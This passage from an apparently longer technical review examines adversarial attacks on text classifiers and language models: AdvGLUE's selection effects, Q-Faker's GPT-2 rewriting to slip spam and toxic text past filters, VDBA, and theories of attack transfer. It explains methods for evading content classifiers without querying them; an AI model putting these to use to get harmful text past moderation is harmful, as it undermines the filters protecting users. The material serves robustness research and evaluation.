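SemAttack's developers suggest that texts made to fool a more robust model transfer better. A simpler explanation is that those texts have more altered words. In the white-box tests, SemAttack had to change 15.1% of the words to fool the LSTM but only 4.7% to fool BERT, which is about 20 words compared with six in an average Yelp review of 135 words. A review with 20 altered words is likely to be hard for any classifier to label correctly, whichever model the attacker used to choose them.

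### How AdvGLUE chose its examples

A year before SemAttack, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) introduced AdvGLUE in *Adversarial GLUE*, a public test built from sentences altered in similar ways. It uses five tasks from GLUE, a widely used set of language-understanding tests: judging the sentiment of film reviews, recognising duplicate questions, and three tasks that involve deciding whether one text follows from another or answers it. The main test set has 4,978 examples from 14 attack methods.

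The surrogates were BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. Wang and colleagues ran eight automatic attacks on them, including TextFooler, BERT-ATTACK and TextBugger, which puts typos into the words that matter most. Another, CompAttack, combines several kinds of word change in one white-box search, and *aiXamine* (2025), which describes a platform for testing language models, lists it as SemAttack. The altered texts then had to pass three checks:

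1. An example made on one surrogate also had to fool the other two.
2. Word-level attacks could change no more than 15% of the words. For attacks that rewrite whole sentences, Wang and colleagues kept the versions that an automatic measure scored as closest to the original.
3. Five crowdworkers labelled each remaining example. At least four had to agree, and their answer had to match the original label.

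Few of the altered sentences passed the checks. On film reviews, TextFooler's success rate against the surrogates fell from 95.4% to 9.0% after the checks, and on MNLI, a task much like SNLI, it fell from 61.5% to 1.6%. TextBugger did best on MNLI, falling from 69.4% to 8.9%, probably because people can usually understand a sentence despite a typo, while a substituted synonym may change its meaning.

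The paper's abstract attributes this to poor quality, stating that around 90% of examples change the meaning or mislead people too. That overstates the problem, since most of the discarded examples never reached a crowdworker. The first two checks removed 60% to 80% of the examples for failing to transfer or changing too many words. Crowdworkers rejected roughly half to two-thirds of the rest, 30% to 40% because they disagreed on the label and 20% to 30% because they agreed on a different one.

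Nobody checked the labels in SemAttack's test with SNLI. DeBERTa Large got 88% of the typo examples in that test wrong, compared with 25% of AdvGLUE's typo examples, averaged over the five tasks, even though Wang and colleagues had selected AdvGLUE's examples for transfer. The tasks and the typos differ, but a gap that large suggests that many of the SNLI examples no longer had valid labels.

The distracting additions and the human-written examples did not go through these checks. These two groups include web links added at random, the phrase "and true is true" repeated five times, and some of the questions from Jia and Liang's AddSent and AddOneSent.

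### How selection inflates transfer

Wang and colleagues describe AdvGLUE as highly transferable, noting that ELECTRA, which was not a surrogate, scored even lower than RoBERTa. But they kept only the automatically altered examples that transferred between their surrogates, and such examples would naturally fool other models too.

An invented case shows how large this effect can be. Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 texts that fool one surrogate. Of these, 800 exploit a quirk of that surrogate and have a 10% chance of fooling any other model. The other 200 exploit a weakness that most models share and have a 70% chance. The attacker keeps only the texts that also fool two more surrogates:

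| | Texts made | Would fool a new model | Kept after selection | Kept texts that fool a new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quirk of one surrogate | 800 | 80 | 8 | 1 |
| Shared weakness | 200 | 140 | 98 | 69 |
| Total | 1,000 | 220 (22%) | 106 | 70 (66%) |

Selection raises the transfer rate from 22% to 66% without any change to the attack or the target, but it reduces the number of successes from 220 to 70.

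The relevant success rate depends on whether the attacker can choose among many messages. Selection requires only surrogate models, so anyone with a query-free attack can do it. A spammer with 1,000 interchangeable drafts can send the 106 best and expect two-thirds of them to work. An attacker who needs to get one particular message past a filter has only about an 11% chance of producing a version that passes selection. If they send whatever version they have, the 22% success rate applies.

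How the texts are selected can also distort comparisons between models. AdvGLUE's altered texts all fooled BERT and RoBERTa, so models that resemble those two should do worse on them than on texts selected another way. The BERT and RoBERTa models in the final test were separate copies with different random seeds, but the attacker had used the same pretrained models and training data, and so knew far more about the target than a query-free attacker usually does.

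### Scores by model

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the ordinary GLUE training data and tested it on both versions. The parameter counts are approximate:

| Model | Parameters | GLUE | AdvGLUE | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Large | 340 million | 85.8 | 33.7 | 52.1 |
| ELECTRA Large | 335 million | 93.2 | 41.7 | 51.5 |
| RoBERTa Large | 355 million | 91.4 | 50.2 | 41.2 |
| T5 Large | 770 million | 90.4 | 56.8 | 33.6 |
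| ALBERT XXLarge | 230 million | 91.9 | 59.2 | 32.7 |
| DeBERTa Large | 400 million | 92.7 | 60.9 | 31.8 |
| BERT with SMART | 340 million | 85.7 | 30.3 | 55.4 |
| RoBERTa with SMART | 355 million | 92.6 | 53.7 | 38.9 |
| RoBERTa with FreeLB | 355 million | 92.3 | 50.5 | 41.8 |
| RoBERTa with InfoBERT | 355 million | 89.1 | 46.0 | 43.0 |

Parameter count explains very little of the difference in scores. ALBERT has the fewest parameters and the second-best score, while T5 has the most and comes third among the models without special training. BERT, ELECTRA and RoBERTa are almost the same size, but their scores span 16 points. ALBERT is small only by parameter count, because it reuses one set of weights in all its layers and so does much more computation than that count suggests. The range of sizes is also narrow, from 230 million to 770 million parameters, and later experiments with fine-tuned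 classifiers have covered a far wider one.

Accuracy on ordinary text doesn't reliably predict robustness either. ELECTRA has the highest GLUE score of all the models but the second-lowest AdvGLUE score among those without special training.

Selection explains only part of BERT's low score, because BERT did even worse on the examples that people had written. Some of these come from ANLI, a dataset whose writers were trying to fool particular models, including BERT, but nobody had selected the others for fooling BERT. On the 57 questions from Jia and Liang's work, where the right answer is always that the sentence does not answer the question, BERT scored 10.5% and DeBERTa 54.4%. Guessing would have got about half of them right, so BERT was evidently mistaking the distracting sentence for an answer.

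SMART, FreeLB and InfoBERT are training methods meant to make models more robust. SMART raised RoBERTa's score by 3.5 points and lowered BERT's by 3.4. FreeLB made almost no difference to RoBERTa's average, but on MNLI it cut the score from 50.8 to 31.6 on one half of the test and from 39.6 to 27.6 on the other. DeBERTa Large scored 58.4 and 52.5 on those halves. In SemAttack's test on the very similar SNLI task, however, the FreeLB model was much more robust than DeBERTa, so the ranking of the two models depends on which attack produced the examples. This may be because SemAttack's edits sometimes changed the correct answer, and DeBERTa, being better at interpreting text, more often gave the new answer and was marked wrong.

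The gap between the two scores compares different sets of questions, so it is not an attack success rate. Some of AdvGLUE's questions, such as those that require reasoning about numbers, were hard to begin with, and a model may fail them without any attack. Individual crowdworkers matched the majority answer on 85% to 92% of the checked examples, depending on the task, but a figure of at least 80% was nearly guaranteed because the test includes only examples on which at least four out of five people agreed.

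### Chat models

Researchers usually test chat models on AdvGLUE by prompting them, without fine-tuning. For example, a prompt might ask whether a review is positive or negative and tell the model to answer with one of those words. The scores therefore depend partly on how well the model follows instructions, which makes them hard to compare with the scores from 2021.

DecodingTrust, a set of tests from 2023, introduced AdvGLUE++, a successor to AdvGLUE. To create it, DecodingTrust ran five word-level attacks on three newer surrogate models, Alpaca-7B, Vicuna-13B and StableVicuna-13B, using the probabilities those models gave to each possible answer. The attacks queried only these three models, so the examples are query-free for any other model.

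In *Decomposed Trust*, Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025) tested the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and 13B on AdvGLUE++ and measured how far accuracy fell between ordinary GLUE questions and the altered ones. Accuracy generally fell more for the 13B models than for the 7B models, and more for chat models than for base models. Further fine-tuning on mathematics or programming often made the drop larger.

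A fall in accuracy is a poor measure of whether larger models are less robust, because a model that starts near the level of guessing has little accuracy to lose. Suppose a small model falls from 60% to 40% and a large one from 90% to 65%. The large model loses more points (25 compared with 20), but it still answers more of the altered questions correctly and loses a smaller share of its original accuracy (28% compared with 33%).

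The same problem affects another finding, that compressing the 13-billion-parameter base model to half its size often made it more robust. Compression replaces each large matrix of weights with two smaller ones, which discards some of what the model has learned. The compressed models did up to 40% worse on a test of ethical judgement, so they had probably lost some general ability, which may partly explain a smaller fall in accuracy.

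The surrogates may also matter. All three were fine-tuned from the original LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2, and two of them have 13 billion parameters. That alone might make examples generated on them more effective against the larger Llama 2 model.

Asante and colleagues attribute the chat models' greater losses to their training to follow instructions, which could make them comply with an attack. That explanation makes sense for text that tells the model to do something, but less so for a film review with a misspelled adjective, which contains no instruction. A chat model that does better on ordinary questions would also have more accuracy to lose.

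They also measured which layers reacted most to the altered text. In every model, it was the embedding layer, where the words enter. This resembles SemAttack's approach of searching for changes in the embeddings.

### The limits of a fixed test

*Robustness in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, still lists AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ as standard tests of resistance to common attacks on text, although AdvGLUE's examples were four years old by then.

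Wang and colleagues published about a tenth of the examples and kept the rest hidden, so anyone who wants a score on the main test has to upload their model to a server. This isn't possible for a commercial model whose weights are private, so tests of commercial models are likely to rely on the published examples. *aiXamine* uses 576 AdvGLUE prompts, few enough that chance alone can easily move a score by two points in either direction.

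Published examples can end up in the training data of later models, and a model trained on an altered sentence and its label may have memorised the answer. Keeping the altered sentences private doesn't fully prevent this, because Wang and colleagues made them from GLUE's development sets, which had been public with their labels for years. A model that has memorised an original sentence may give the same label when two words are changed. A rising AdvGLUE score can therefore mean that newer models are more robust, or that their training data included the test sentences or the originals. Researchers could separate the two explanations by applying the same attacks to unpublished text and comparing the scores.

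A fixed test also keeps any mistakes it contains. One film review that *aiXamine* uses as an example begins, "This casting travesty transcends our preconceived vision of the holy republic". A careful reader could call that positive or negative. Once models get most of the clear examples right, ambiguous ones like this make up a growing share of their errors.

The more serious limit is that the examples are fixed. They misled BERT and RoBERTa in 2021, but a newer model may have weaknesses that neither of those shared. A real attacker would use a current surrogate, as DecodingTrust did when it reran the old attacks on newer models. Leaving aside bad labels, a model's error rate on AdvGLUE is therefore only a lower bound on the error rate that a query-free attack could cause.

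However, a fixed test has an advantage for comparing models of different sizes. Every model gets the same text, so a larger model can't score better merely because the attacker's search worked less well on it.

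## Q-Faker: attacking text classifiers through a small surrogate

Q-Faker, which Na and colleagues published in April 2025, keeps the first half of a text and uses GPT-2 to write a new second half, whereas SemAttack and TextFooler replace individual words. It makes one attempt per text without querying the target. Its success rate against classifiers that detect spam, toxic comments, disinformation and sensitive company information ranged from 0.7% to 54.6% across datasets.

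### How Q-Faker writes the new half

The surrogate is GPT-2 Medium with an added classification layer. Only that layer is trained for the task. GPT-2's own parameters stay frozen, so the same network can both continue a text and classify it. (GPT-2 Medium has about 355 million parameters, three times as many as BERT-base, the main target. It is small only next to current language models.)

At each step, GPT-2 assigns a probability to every possible next word. Without Q-Faker, it would probably continue a spam email with more spam. The classification layer scores how much the text looks like spam, and Q-Faker uses the gradient of that score to shift GPT-2's probabilities towards words that make the text look like ordinary email.

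If the shift is too strong, the result is a string of harmless words that make no sense. Q-Faker therefore blends the shifted probabilities with the original ones. The usual form of this blend is:

p(word) ∝ p_shifted(word)^λ × p_original(word)^(1 − λ)

Na and colleagues set λ to 0.97, which gives the original probabilities little influence. For example, if GPT-2 first gave a word a probability of 0.1% and the shift raised it to 20%, the formula gives about 17% before rescaling.

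The attacker needs to know the target's task and have labelled examples of it, but doesn't need the target's own training data. Na and colleagues used two datasets for each task, training the surrogate on one and the target on the other. For example, they attacked a spam filter trained on the Assassin dataset using a surrogate trained on the Enron emails. This is a stricter test than SemAttack's, where the surrogate and the targets were trained on the same dataset.

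### Ten queries against none

The main test used 1,000 texts from each of eight datasets, with a separate BERT-base classifier for each. Q-Faker succeeded on 54.6% and 43.3% of texts in the two sensitive-information datasets, but only 5.1% and 0.7% in the two spam datasets. On three of the four toxicity and disinformation datasets, it had a higher success rate than any other attack tested. On the fourth, HSOL, a set of short posts labelled for hate speech and offensive language, its success rate was 2.7 percentage points lower than CT-GAT's. CT-GAT rewrites text using a trained model whose training data included HSOL.

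Most rival attacks did very badly. On the toxicity and disinformation datasets, TextFooler's success rate was never above 0.2%. But Na and colleagues allowed the rival attacks only ten queries per text, far fewer than these attacks normally use.

A limit on queries is practical because a large number of them makes an attack easier to detect, as Enhos, Wein and Alfeld point out in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*. But ten queries are too few for TextFooler to find out which words matter. A comment of 58 words, the average length in the Jigsaw toxicity dataset, takes about 58 queries before the first replacement. TextFooler fooled BERT on only one of the four datasets, HSOL, whose posts average 14 words.

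Other studies indicate what a normal query budget is. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025) presents an attack as efficient at an average of 62.63 queries, a quarter of what its competitors need. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024), a limit of 50 queries held back BERT-ATTACK, although 50 were enough for a good number of successes on texts averaging 24 words.

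The ten-query comparison therefore shows mainly that query-based attacks fail when they get almost no queries. An attacker who couldn't query the target would run TextFooler to completion on a surrogate and send the result. Na and colleagues did test this, on a smaller scale. They gave the rivals unlimited queries to a BERT model, then tried the altered texts on a convolutional network trained on different data. The table shows the success rates on that network:

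| Dataset | Average words | TextFooler | BERT-ATTACK | CT-GAT | Q-Faker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSOL (toxicity) | 14 | 37.0% | 49.4% | 43.2% | 49.4% |
| FAS (sensitive information) | 29 | 6.8% | 33.8% | 4.0% | 64.6% |
| Amazon-LB (disinformation) | 100 | 4.4% | 4.0% | 4.2% | 6.4% |
| Assassin (spam) | 309 | 4.9% | 17.7% | 11.2% | 23.5% |

Q-Faker is still first or tied for first on every dataset, but its lead over the best rival is under six points on three of them. It is far ahead only on FAS. The target is not a pretrained transformer, so we can infer little about BERT from the rates, but the comparison between attacks is much fairer than the one with ten queries.

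### Why success varies so much between tasks

Text length probably explains part of the spread. The texts in the two sensitive-information datasets average 22 and 29 words, while the spam emails average about 310. If Q-Faker keeps half of a spam email, about 155 of the original words remain, with plenty of signs that it is spam. Keeping half of a 22-word sentence leaves only 11, and the detail that made the sentence sensitive may well be among the words not kept.

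But length can't be the whole explanation. On the convolutional network, Q-Faker did almost four times as well on spam emails as on Amazon-LB, whose texts are a third as long.

Q-Faker's success also depends on the target model. It fooled the convolutional network on 23.5% of Assassin emails, but its success rate against BERT was at most 5.1% on either spam dataset, so BERT seems to be harder to fool with rewritten spam. BERT's accuracy on ordinary text doesn't explain why the attack's success differs between tasks, though. Its spam classifiers were 98.4% and 99.6% accurate, and its sensitive-information classifiers were nearly as accurate, at 95.9% and 97.4%.

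The surrogate's and target's datasets may also be more alike for some tasks than for others. A surrogate trained on one company's emails could learn to rely on names and phrases that don't affect a filter trained on other emails. The results don't separate this effect from that of length, because Na and colleagues always trained the surrogate on a different dataset from the target's.

An explanation less favorable to Q-Faker is that the new half of the text sometimes changes the correct label. An email that starts as spam is still spam when its ending changes, but a sentence may stop being sensitive once its second half is replaced. If many successes came from changed labels, we would expect roughly this pattern, with high success rates on sensitive information and low ones on spam.

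### Whether the rewritten text keeps its label

Q-Faker is more likely to change the correct label than attacks that replace a few words, because it discards half of the original text.

In an example that Na and colleagues give from a sensitive-information dataset, Q-Faker changed "both frevert and whalley were part of enrons office of the chairman" to "both frevert and whalley were part of the same enrons group". The new sentence no longer mentions the chairman's office. If that was the sensitive part, a classifier that labels the new sentence as not sensitive is correct. CT-GAT's version is full of typos, such as "frev3rt" and "ofifce", but keeps every fact in the original.

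The ablations, which vary one setting at a time, add to the doubt. On Jigsaw, keeping less than half of the original text raised the success rate but sharply reduced the similarity in meaning. Raising λ, which gives the adversarial shift more influence, improved success only slightly, so much of the success on Jigsaw may come simply from replacing half the comment. For example, if all the insults in a toxic comment are in the second half, replacing that half with almost any other text from GPT-2 makes the comment harmless. A useful control would let GPT-2 finish each text without the shift and count how often the target's label changes.

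The best evidence in Q-Faker's favour comes from four human readers, who saw 50 pairs of original and rewritten texts from each of two datasets:

| | First dataset, original | First dataset, rewritten | Second dataset, original | Second dataset, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers gave the correct label | 84% | 82% | 97% | 94% |
| Naturalness (1 to 5) | 3.93 | 4.11 | 3.64 | 3.87 |

The readers also scored how well the rewritten texts preserved the original meaning, giving an average of about 3.8 out of 5 on both datasets. If half of the rewritten texts in FAS, the first dataset and the one where Q-Faker works best, no longer fit their original label, the readers' accuracy would have dropped by much more than two points.

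This is reassuring about rewritten texts in general, but less so about the ones that fooled the target. Na and colleagues describe the pairs as a random selection, which may include failed attacks. Suppose 25 of the 50 rewritten FAS texts fooled BERT. The readers disagreed with the original label on 18% of the rewritten texts, or nine out of 50, and all nine could be among those 25. In that case 36% of the successes would be doubtful. (The real share is probably much lower, since readers also disagreed with the label on 16% of the originals.)

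The second dataset is also unclear, because the paper's text lists HSOL but its results table lists Assassin. If it was Assassin, a random sample of 50 would contain only two or three successful attacks, and the 94% would be almost no evidence about them.

The automatic checks measure similarity and fluency, not whether a text keeps its label. The similarity score compares vectors that a sentence encoder produces to represent each text's meaning. Q-Faker's texts scored 0.75 against the originals on Amazon-LB but only 0.53 to 0.57 on HSOL, Jigsaw and the other disinformation dataset. BERT-ATTACK scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on those three.

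Na and colleagues put more weight on fluency, where Q-Faker did well. On Amazon-LB, its texts had a perplexity of 26, compared with 1,281 for BERT-ATTACK. They also had slightly fewer grammatical errors than the originals. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so text written by a language model has an advantage.

A ChatGPT model also compared Q-Faker's altered texts with those from two other attacks, using 166 pairs for each. It judged that Q-Faker preserved the meaning better than CT-GAT in 95 pairs and worse in 71. Against BERT-ATTACK, the count was 84 to 82. These judgements are relative, so the original label could be wrong for both texts in a pair.

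Q-Faker's texts were also hard to detect. On Amazon-LB, a detector for adversarial text had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 51.8% on Q-Faker, 55.0% on TextFooler and 82.1% on BERT-ATTACK. Evading detection is useful to an attacker, but a detector would also find nothing in a fluent text whose correct label had really changed.

### Other targets, including large language models

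Na and colleagues tested the attack on six kinds of pretrained model: BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet, DeBERTa, DistilBERT and ALBERT. Q-Faker's success rates on the other models were mostly close to its rates on BERT-base or higher, while CT-GAT's were lower in every case. On BERT-small, which was also tested, Q-Faker's result for HSOL was almost the same as on BERT-base.

A query-free attacker wants this consistency, and it makes sense for an attack that uses no information from BERT. But it would also appear if the rewriting changed the correct labels, since every accurate classifier should change its prediction when, for example, a rewritten comment is no longer toxic.

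The most interesting results for model size come from four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, at least 60 times as many as BERT-base. They classified the texts from a prompt, without fine-tuning for the task. CT-GAT and Q-Faker had these success rates:

| Target | Spam: accuracy on ordinary text | Spam: CT-GAT | Spam: Q-Faker | HSOL: accuracy on ordinary text | HSOL: CT-GAT | HSOL: Q-Faker |
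|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 98.4% | 1.0% | 2.9% | 97.6% | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.9% | 4.9% | 13.0% | 96.3% | 7.6% | 43.9% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 63.2% | 3.2% | 8.0% | 92.2% | 7.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma2-9B | 98.7% | 0.3% | 11.3% | 96.3% | 3.2% | 42.8% |

On HSOL, CT-GAT fooled the small convolutional network 43.2% of the time but none of the four large models more than 8.5% of the time. Q-Faker's rate was 49.4% on the small network and still about 43% on three of the four large models. Large models may be able to interpret misspelled text, such as CT-GAT's, but be nearly as easy to fool as small ones with fluent new text. Alternatively, many of Q-Faker's posts may no longer have been offensive, and the large models may have correctly classified them as inoffensive.

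If the human readers saw posts from HSOL, their 94% accuracy on rewritten posts is evidence against the second interpretation, but if they saw posts from Assassin, nobody checked the labels of the toxic posts by hand.

DeepSeek-7B doesn't fit either reading well. Q-Faker fooled it on only 8.8% of HSOL posts, although it was the least accurate of the four on ordinary posts. The table has one model of each kind and doesn't compare sizes within a family, so it can't isolate the effect of size. It shows that a classifier with billions of parameters can give the wrong answer, or at least a different one, on text that an attacker prepared with a much smaller model.

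### Attacking without labelled data

VDBA (Victim Data-based Adversarial Attack), another query-free attack from 2025, doesn't need labelled examples. The attacker starts with texts of the kind the target handles, uses public pretrained models to group similar ones, and treats the groups as labels. They then train several surrogates on these labels, in case any one surrogate draws the boundary between labels in the wrong place. Finally, they run several existing attacks on the surrogates and keep the altered text that best combines similarity to the original with success at fooling the surrogates.

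VDBA and Q-Faker therefore suit different attackers. Someone attacking a filter for sensitive documents may not have access to the company's documents, but could train Q-Faker's surrogate on a public dataset for the same task. Someone who has many unlabelled customer messages but no public dataset that matches them would be better off with VDBA.

VDBA's developers tested it on Emotion, a dataset of short messages labelled with one of six emotions, and on SST5, a dataset of film review sentences labelled with one of five grades of sentiment. They report that VDBA improved the attack success rate by 52.08% over earlier methods without making any queries. They also tested it on large language models, including Qwen2 and models from the GPT family, where the highest success rate was 45.99%.

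That figure is close to Q-Faker's 43.9% on Mistral-7B, but the tasks are very different. Q-Faker has to flip a classifier's label between harmful and harmless. With five or six labels, there are more ways for the classifier to be wrong, and on SST5, as with SemAttack's star ratings, a shift of one grade can be enough. Even without an attack, BERT models assign the exact grade to only a little over half of SST5's sentences, so many of the sentences must be close to the boundary between two grades.

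Because VDBA uses existing attacks, it should keep more of the original text than Q-Faker does, but its edits may still change the correct label. On a five-grade scale, replacing "superb" with "good" may be enough to do so.

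## Why an input that fools one model can fool another

Q-Faker and VDBA both depend on a surrogate that makes some of the same mistakes as the target. If the two models' mistakes were independent, an altered text that fooled the surrogate would be no more likely to fool the target than one that didn't. Separately trained models start from different random parameters and may differ in design and training data, so it isn't obvious why they should share mistakes.

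Most theories of transfer come from image classifiers, where an attack can change every pixel by a tiny amount. Later work on language models finds that attacks on the text transfer very differently from attacks on the vectors inside the model.

### Early explanations from image classifiers

An image of 784 pixels can be treated as a point in a space with 784 dimensions. A classifier divides this space into regions with different labels, and an attack moves the point across a boundary into a region with the wrong label. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) proposed that attacks transfer because the wrong regions of different models overlap. They trained two small networks on images of handwritten digits and looked for directions, all at right angles to each other, in which a limited change would fool the first network. The average image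 had about 44 such directions, and about 25 of them also fooled the second network. For two convolutional networks, about 15 directions fooled the first, and only two of those also fooled the second.

The two models' boundaries were also close together. In the direction of an attack, the first network's boundary was 1.64 units from the average image, and the second network's boundary was only 0.32 units from the first. A change of about two units would therefore usually cross both boundaries, and the attacks in the study used changes of five units. An attacker who goes well past the surrogate's boundary has a good chance of crossing the target's too.

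One of their attacks suggests that the data is part of the reason adversarial inputs transfer between models. They shifted each image of a 3 or a 7 slightly towards the other class, using the difference between the average images of the two digits. This requires examples of each class but no surrogate model. It cut the accuracy of a linear model from 98.2% to 39% and that of a neural network from 99.3% to 43%, although a person could still read the digits. A convolutional network's accuracy fell less, from 99.9% to 76%.

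Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out what transfer should depend on when the change is small. An attacker with a surrogate moves the input in the direction that increases the surrogate's loss (a measure of its error) fastest, which is the direction of its gradient. If the change has size ε, the target's loss increases by approximately

ε × ‖target's gradient‖ × cos θ

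where θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. A white-box attacker would follow the target's own gradient, so θ would be zero and the cosine would be 1. The cosine is therefore the share of the white-box effect that transfers. If it is 0.4, the attack from the surrogate does 40% as much damage as a white-box attack, and if the gradients are at right angles, it does none.

Transfer also depends on the length of the target's gradient, which measures how sharply the target's loss responds to small changes in the input. This length is the same whichever surrogate the attacker uses. A target with large gradients is easier to fool with any attack that points in roughly the right direction.

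Demontis and colleagues tested this without querying the targets. They trained each surrogate on 5,900 images of digits and each target on a different 5,900. Attacks transferred better between models whose gradients were more closely aligned. Simpler surrogates also worked better on average, even with only a fifth of the surrogate training data. This is probably because a complex model's loss has many small bumps and dips that depend on its particular training examples, and an attack that exploits one of these has no effect on other models. The main findings also held for detectors of malicious Android apps. Attacks on these detectors add whole features to an app, which is closer to editing text than slightly changing pixels is.

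In these results, "simpler" mostly means more strongly regularised, which for a neural network means that training penalised large parameters. The simpler network had as many parameters as the complex one, and Demontis and colleagues warn against comparing complexity between different types of model. The results therefore don't imply that a small language model is a better surrogate than a large one.

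SemAttack found that texts altered to fool an LSTM transferred to BERT much better than the reverse, perhaps only because they contained more altered words. But the choice of surrogate can matter as well, since Demontis and colleagues gave every surrogate the same limit on the size of the change and still found that attacks made with some surrogates transferred better than others.

### Features that several models learn

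The alignment of gradients between separately trained models still needs an explanation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that the cause is in the training data. Images contain patterns that help predict the label but that people don't notice, and a small change can make such a pattern point to the wrong label. The paper calls these patterns "non-robust features". A classifier trained only to be accurate will use any pattern that helps, so two classifiers trained on similar data will tend to learn many of the same ones.

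Their main experiment used a training set in which every image looks mislabelled. For example, they could alter a picture of a dog very slightly so that a classifier labelled it "cat", then put it in the training set as a cat. They chose the wrong label by a fixed rule for each class, so the visible content of the pictures consistently pointed to the wrong answer. A new network trained on these pictures nevertheless got 43.7% of ordinary, unaltered test images right, on a dataset with ten classes where guessing gets 10%. The only useful information in its training set was in the tiny alterations, so these must contain patterns that also occur in real images. (Training on the original data gives 95.3%, so the network was also missing a lot.)

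Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on pictures altered to fool a sixth. The types that learned the most from these pictures were also fooled most often by attacks prepared on the sixth network. Five is a small sample, but the result is what we would expect if attacks transfer through shared features.

Ilyas and colleagues did not test text, but a possible equivalent there is the phrase about an accident and empty windows that Song and colleagues found using an LSTM. Phrases like this may have worked on BERT too because both models had learned that certain words are more common in one kind of review.

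A newer theory concerns how a network stores its features. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, start from the observation that networks represent more features than their representations have dimensions. The features can't all be at right angles to each other, so turning one up also changes the apparent strength of others. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, with each direction of length 1, the network's reading of feature j is

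aⱼ + the sum over all other features of aᵢ × (vⱼ · vᵢ)

The second part, interference, is usually small because few features are active in an ordinary input, but an attacker can turn up many at once. Suppose ten unrelated features each have an overlap of 0.1 with feature j. Turning each of them up by 0.5 raises the reading of feature j by 0.5, although the attacker hasn't changed feature j itself.

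Which features overlap depends on the training data, so models trained on similar data should have similar interference between features. In small artificial networks, the transfer rate rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' feature arrangements became more alike. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) supports a link between the amount of overlap and robustness. In toy models, changing either one changed the other. In a full-sized image classifier, the experiments could only show that changing robustness changed the overlap.

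Neither study used text. Stevinson and colleagues describe crowding as a sufficient but not necessary cause of adversarial examples. The theory also doesn't clearly predict how robustness changes with model size, because a larger language model has more dimensions in which to separate its features but probably also represents more features.

### Two networks that compute the same function

These theories do not explain why image attacks on chat models have proved hard to transfer. Attacks on image classifiers transfer between models, and so do text attacks on chat models. But in 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues and, separately, Rando and colleagues failed to find images that would make one chat model answer harmful requests and also work on others.

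Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that transfer depends on whether the attack changes the input (a data-space attack) or the model's representation of it (a representation-space attack). Their proof compares two networks that always give the same output but represent their inputs differently.

The first network turns an input x into a representation φ(x), a vector of H numbers. It then multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score:

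f(x) = w · φ(x)

The second network has the same representation transformed by an invertible matrix Q, and weights that compensate for the transformation:

φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x)  and  w̃ = Qᵀw

The two transformations cancel, so both networks give the same score for every input:

f̃(x) = (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · (QQ⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x) = f(x)

The equation holds for every input, so if an attacker changes x to x + δ, then f̃(x + δ) = f(x + δ). The attack has exactly the same effect on both networks, whatever Q is. The same is true if the attacker replaces a word, because the proof doesn't require the change to be small or numerical.

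An attacker who adds δ to the representation gets a different result. The score of the first network becomes f(x) + w · δ. The score of the second becomes

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x) + δ) = f(x) + w · (Qδ)

The attack has the same effect on both networks only if w · (Qδ) = w · δ, so Q must preserve the part of the change that affects the score. This holds for every possible change only if Qᵀw = w, which means that both networks have the same final-layer weights.

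A two-dimensional example shows how an attack on one network's representation can leave another network's score unchanged. Let w = (1, 0) and φ(x) = (2, 1), so the score is 2, and suppose a negative score changes the label. In the second network, both vectors are rotated 90 degrees clockwise, so the weights are (0, −1), the representation is (1, −2), and the score is still 2. Adding (−3, 0) to the first network's representation lowers its score to −1 and changes the label. Adding the same vector to the second network's representation gives (−2, −2), which still scores 2. If the attacker had instead changed the input so that the first network's representation became (−1, 1), the second's would have become (1, 1), and both scores would have been −1.

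### How much of an attack survives a random rotation

A rotation by 90 degrees is an extreme case, so Gupta and colleagues work out what happens on average if Q is a random rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. For a given size of change, the most effective attack on the first network points along w. The share of its effect that transfers to the second network is

R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ

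where θ is the angle between w and the rotated vector Qw. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to right angles, so R is usually close to zero. It is as likely to be negative as positive, which means that half the time the attack pushes the second network's score the wrong way.

The average absolute value of R is approximately √(2/(πH)). This is about 1.2% with 4,096 dimensions, as in several language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. An attack that lowers the first network's score by 10 points would typically move the second network's score up or down by about 0.12 points.

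The typical effect shrinks fairly slowly, as one over the square root of the dimension, so four times as many dimensions only halve it. The chance of strong transfer shrinks much faster. The probability that R is at least t in size is no more than

2 × exp(−(H − 1)t²/2)

The table applies both formulas, taking strong transfer to mean that at least a tenth of the effect carries over:

| Dimensions | Average size of the transferred effect | Upper limit on the chance of strong transfer |
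|---|---|---|
| 256 | 5.0% | 56% |
| 1,024 | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| 4,096 | 1.2% | 3 in a billion |

Only the chance of strong transfer falls exponentially. The paper's formula gives the square root for the size of the harm, so the heading that describes the size as falling exponentially is a mistake.

Large language models may still be vulnerable to query-free attacks even though their representations have more dimensions. Someone who sends a message to a chatbot changes its input and cannot add a vector to its representation. Even SemAttack, which searches for changes in BERT's embeddings, converts the result back into words before anyone sends it to another model.

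### Tests on image classifiers and language models

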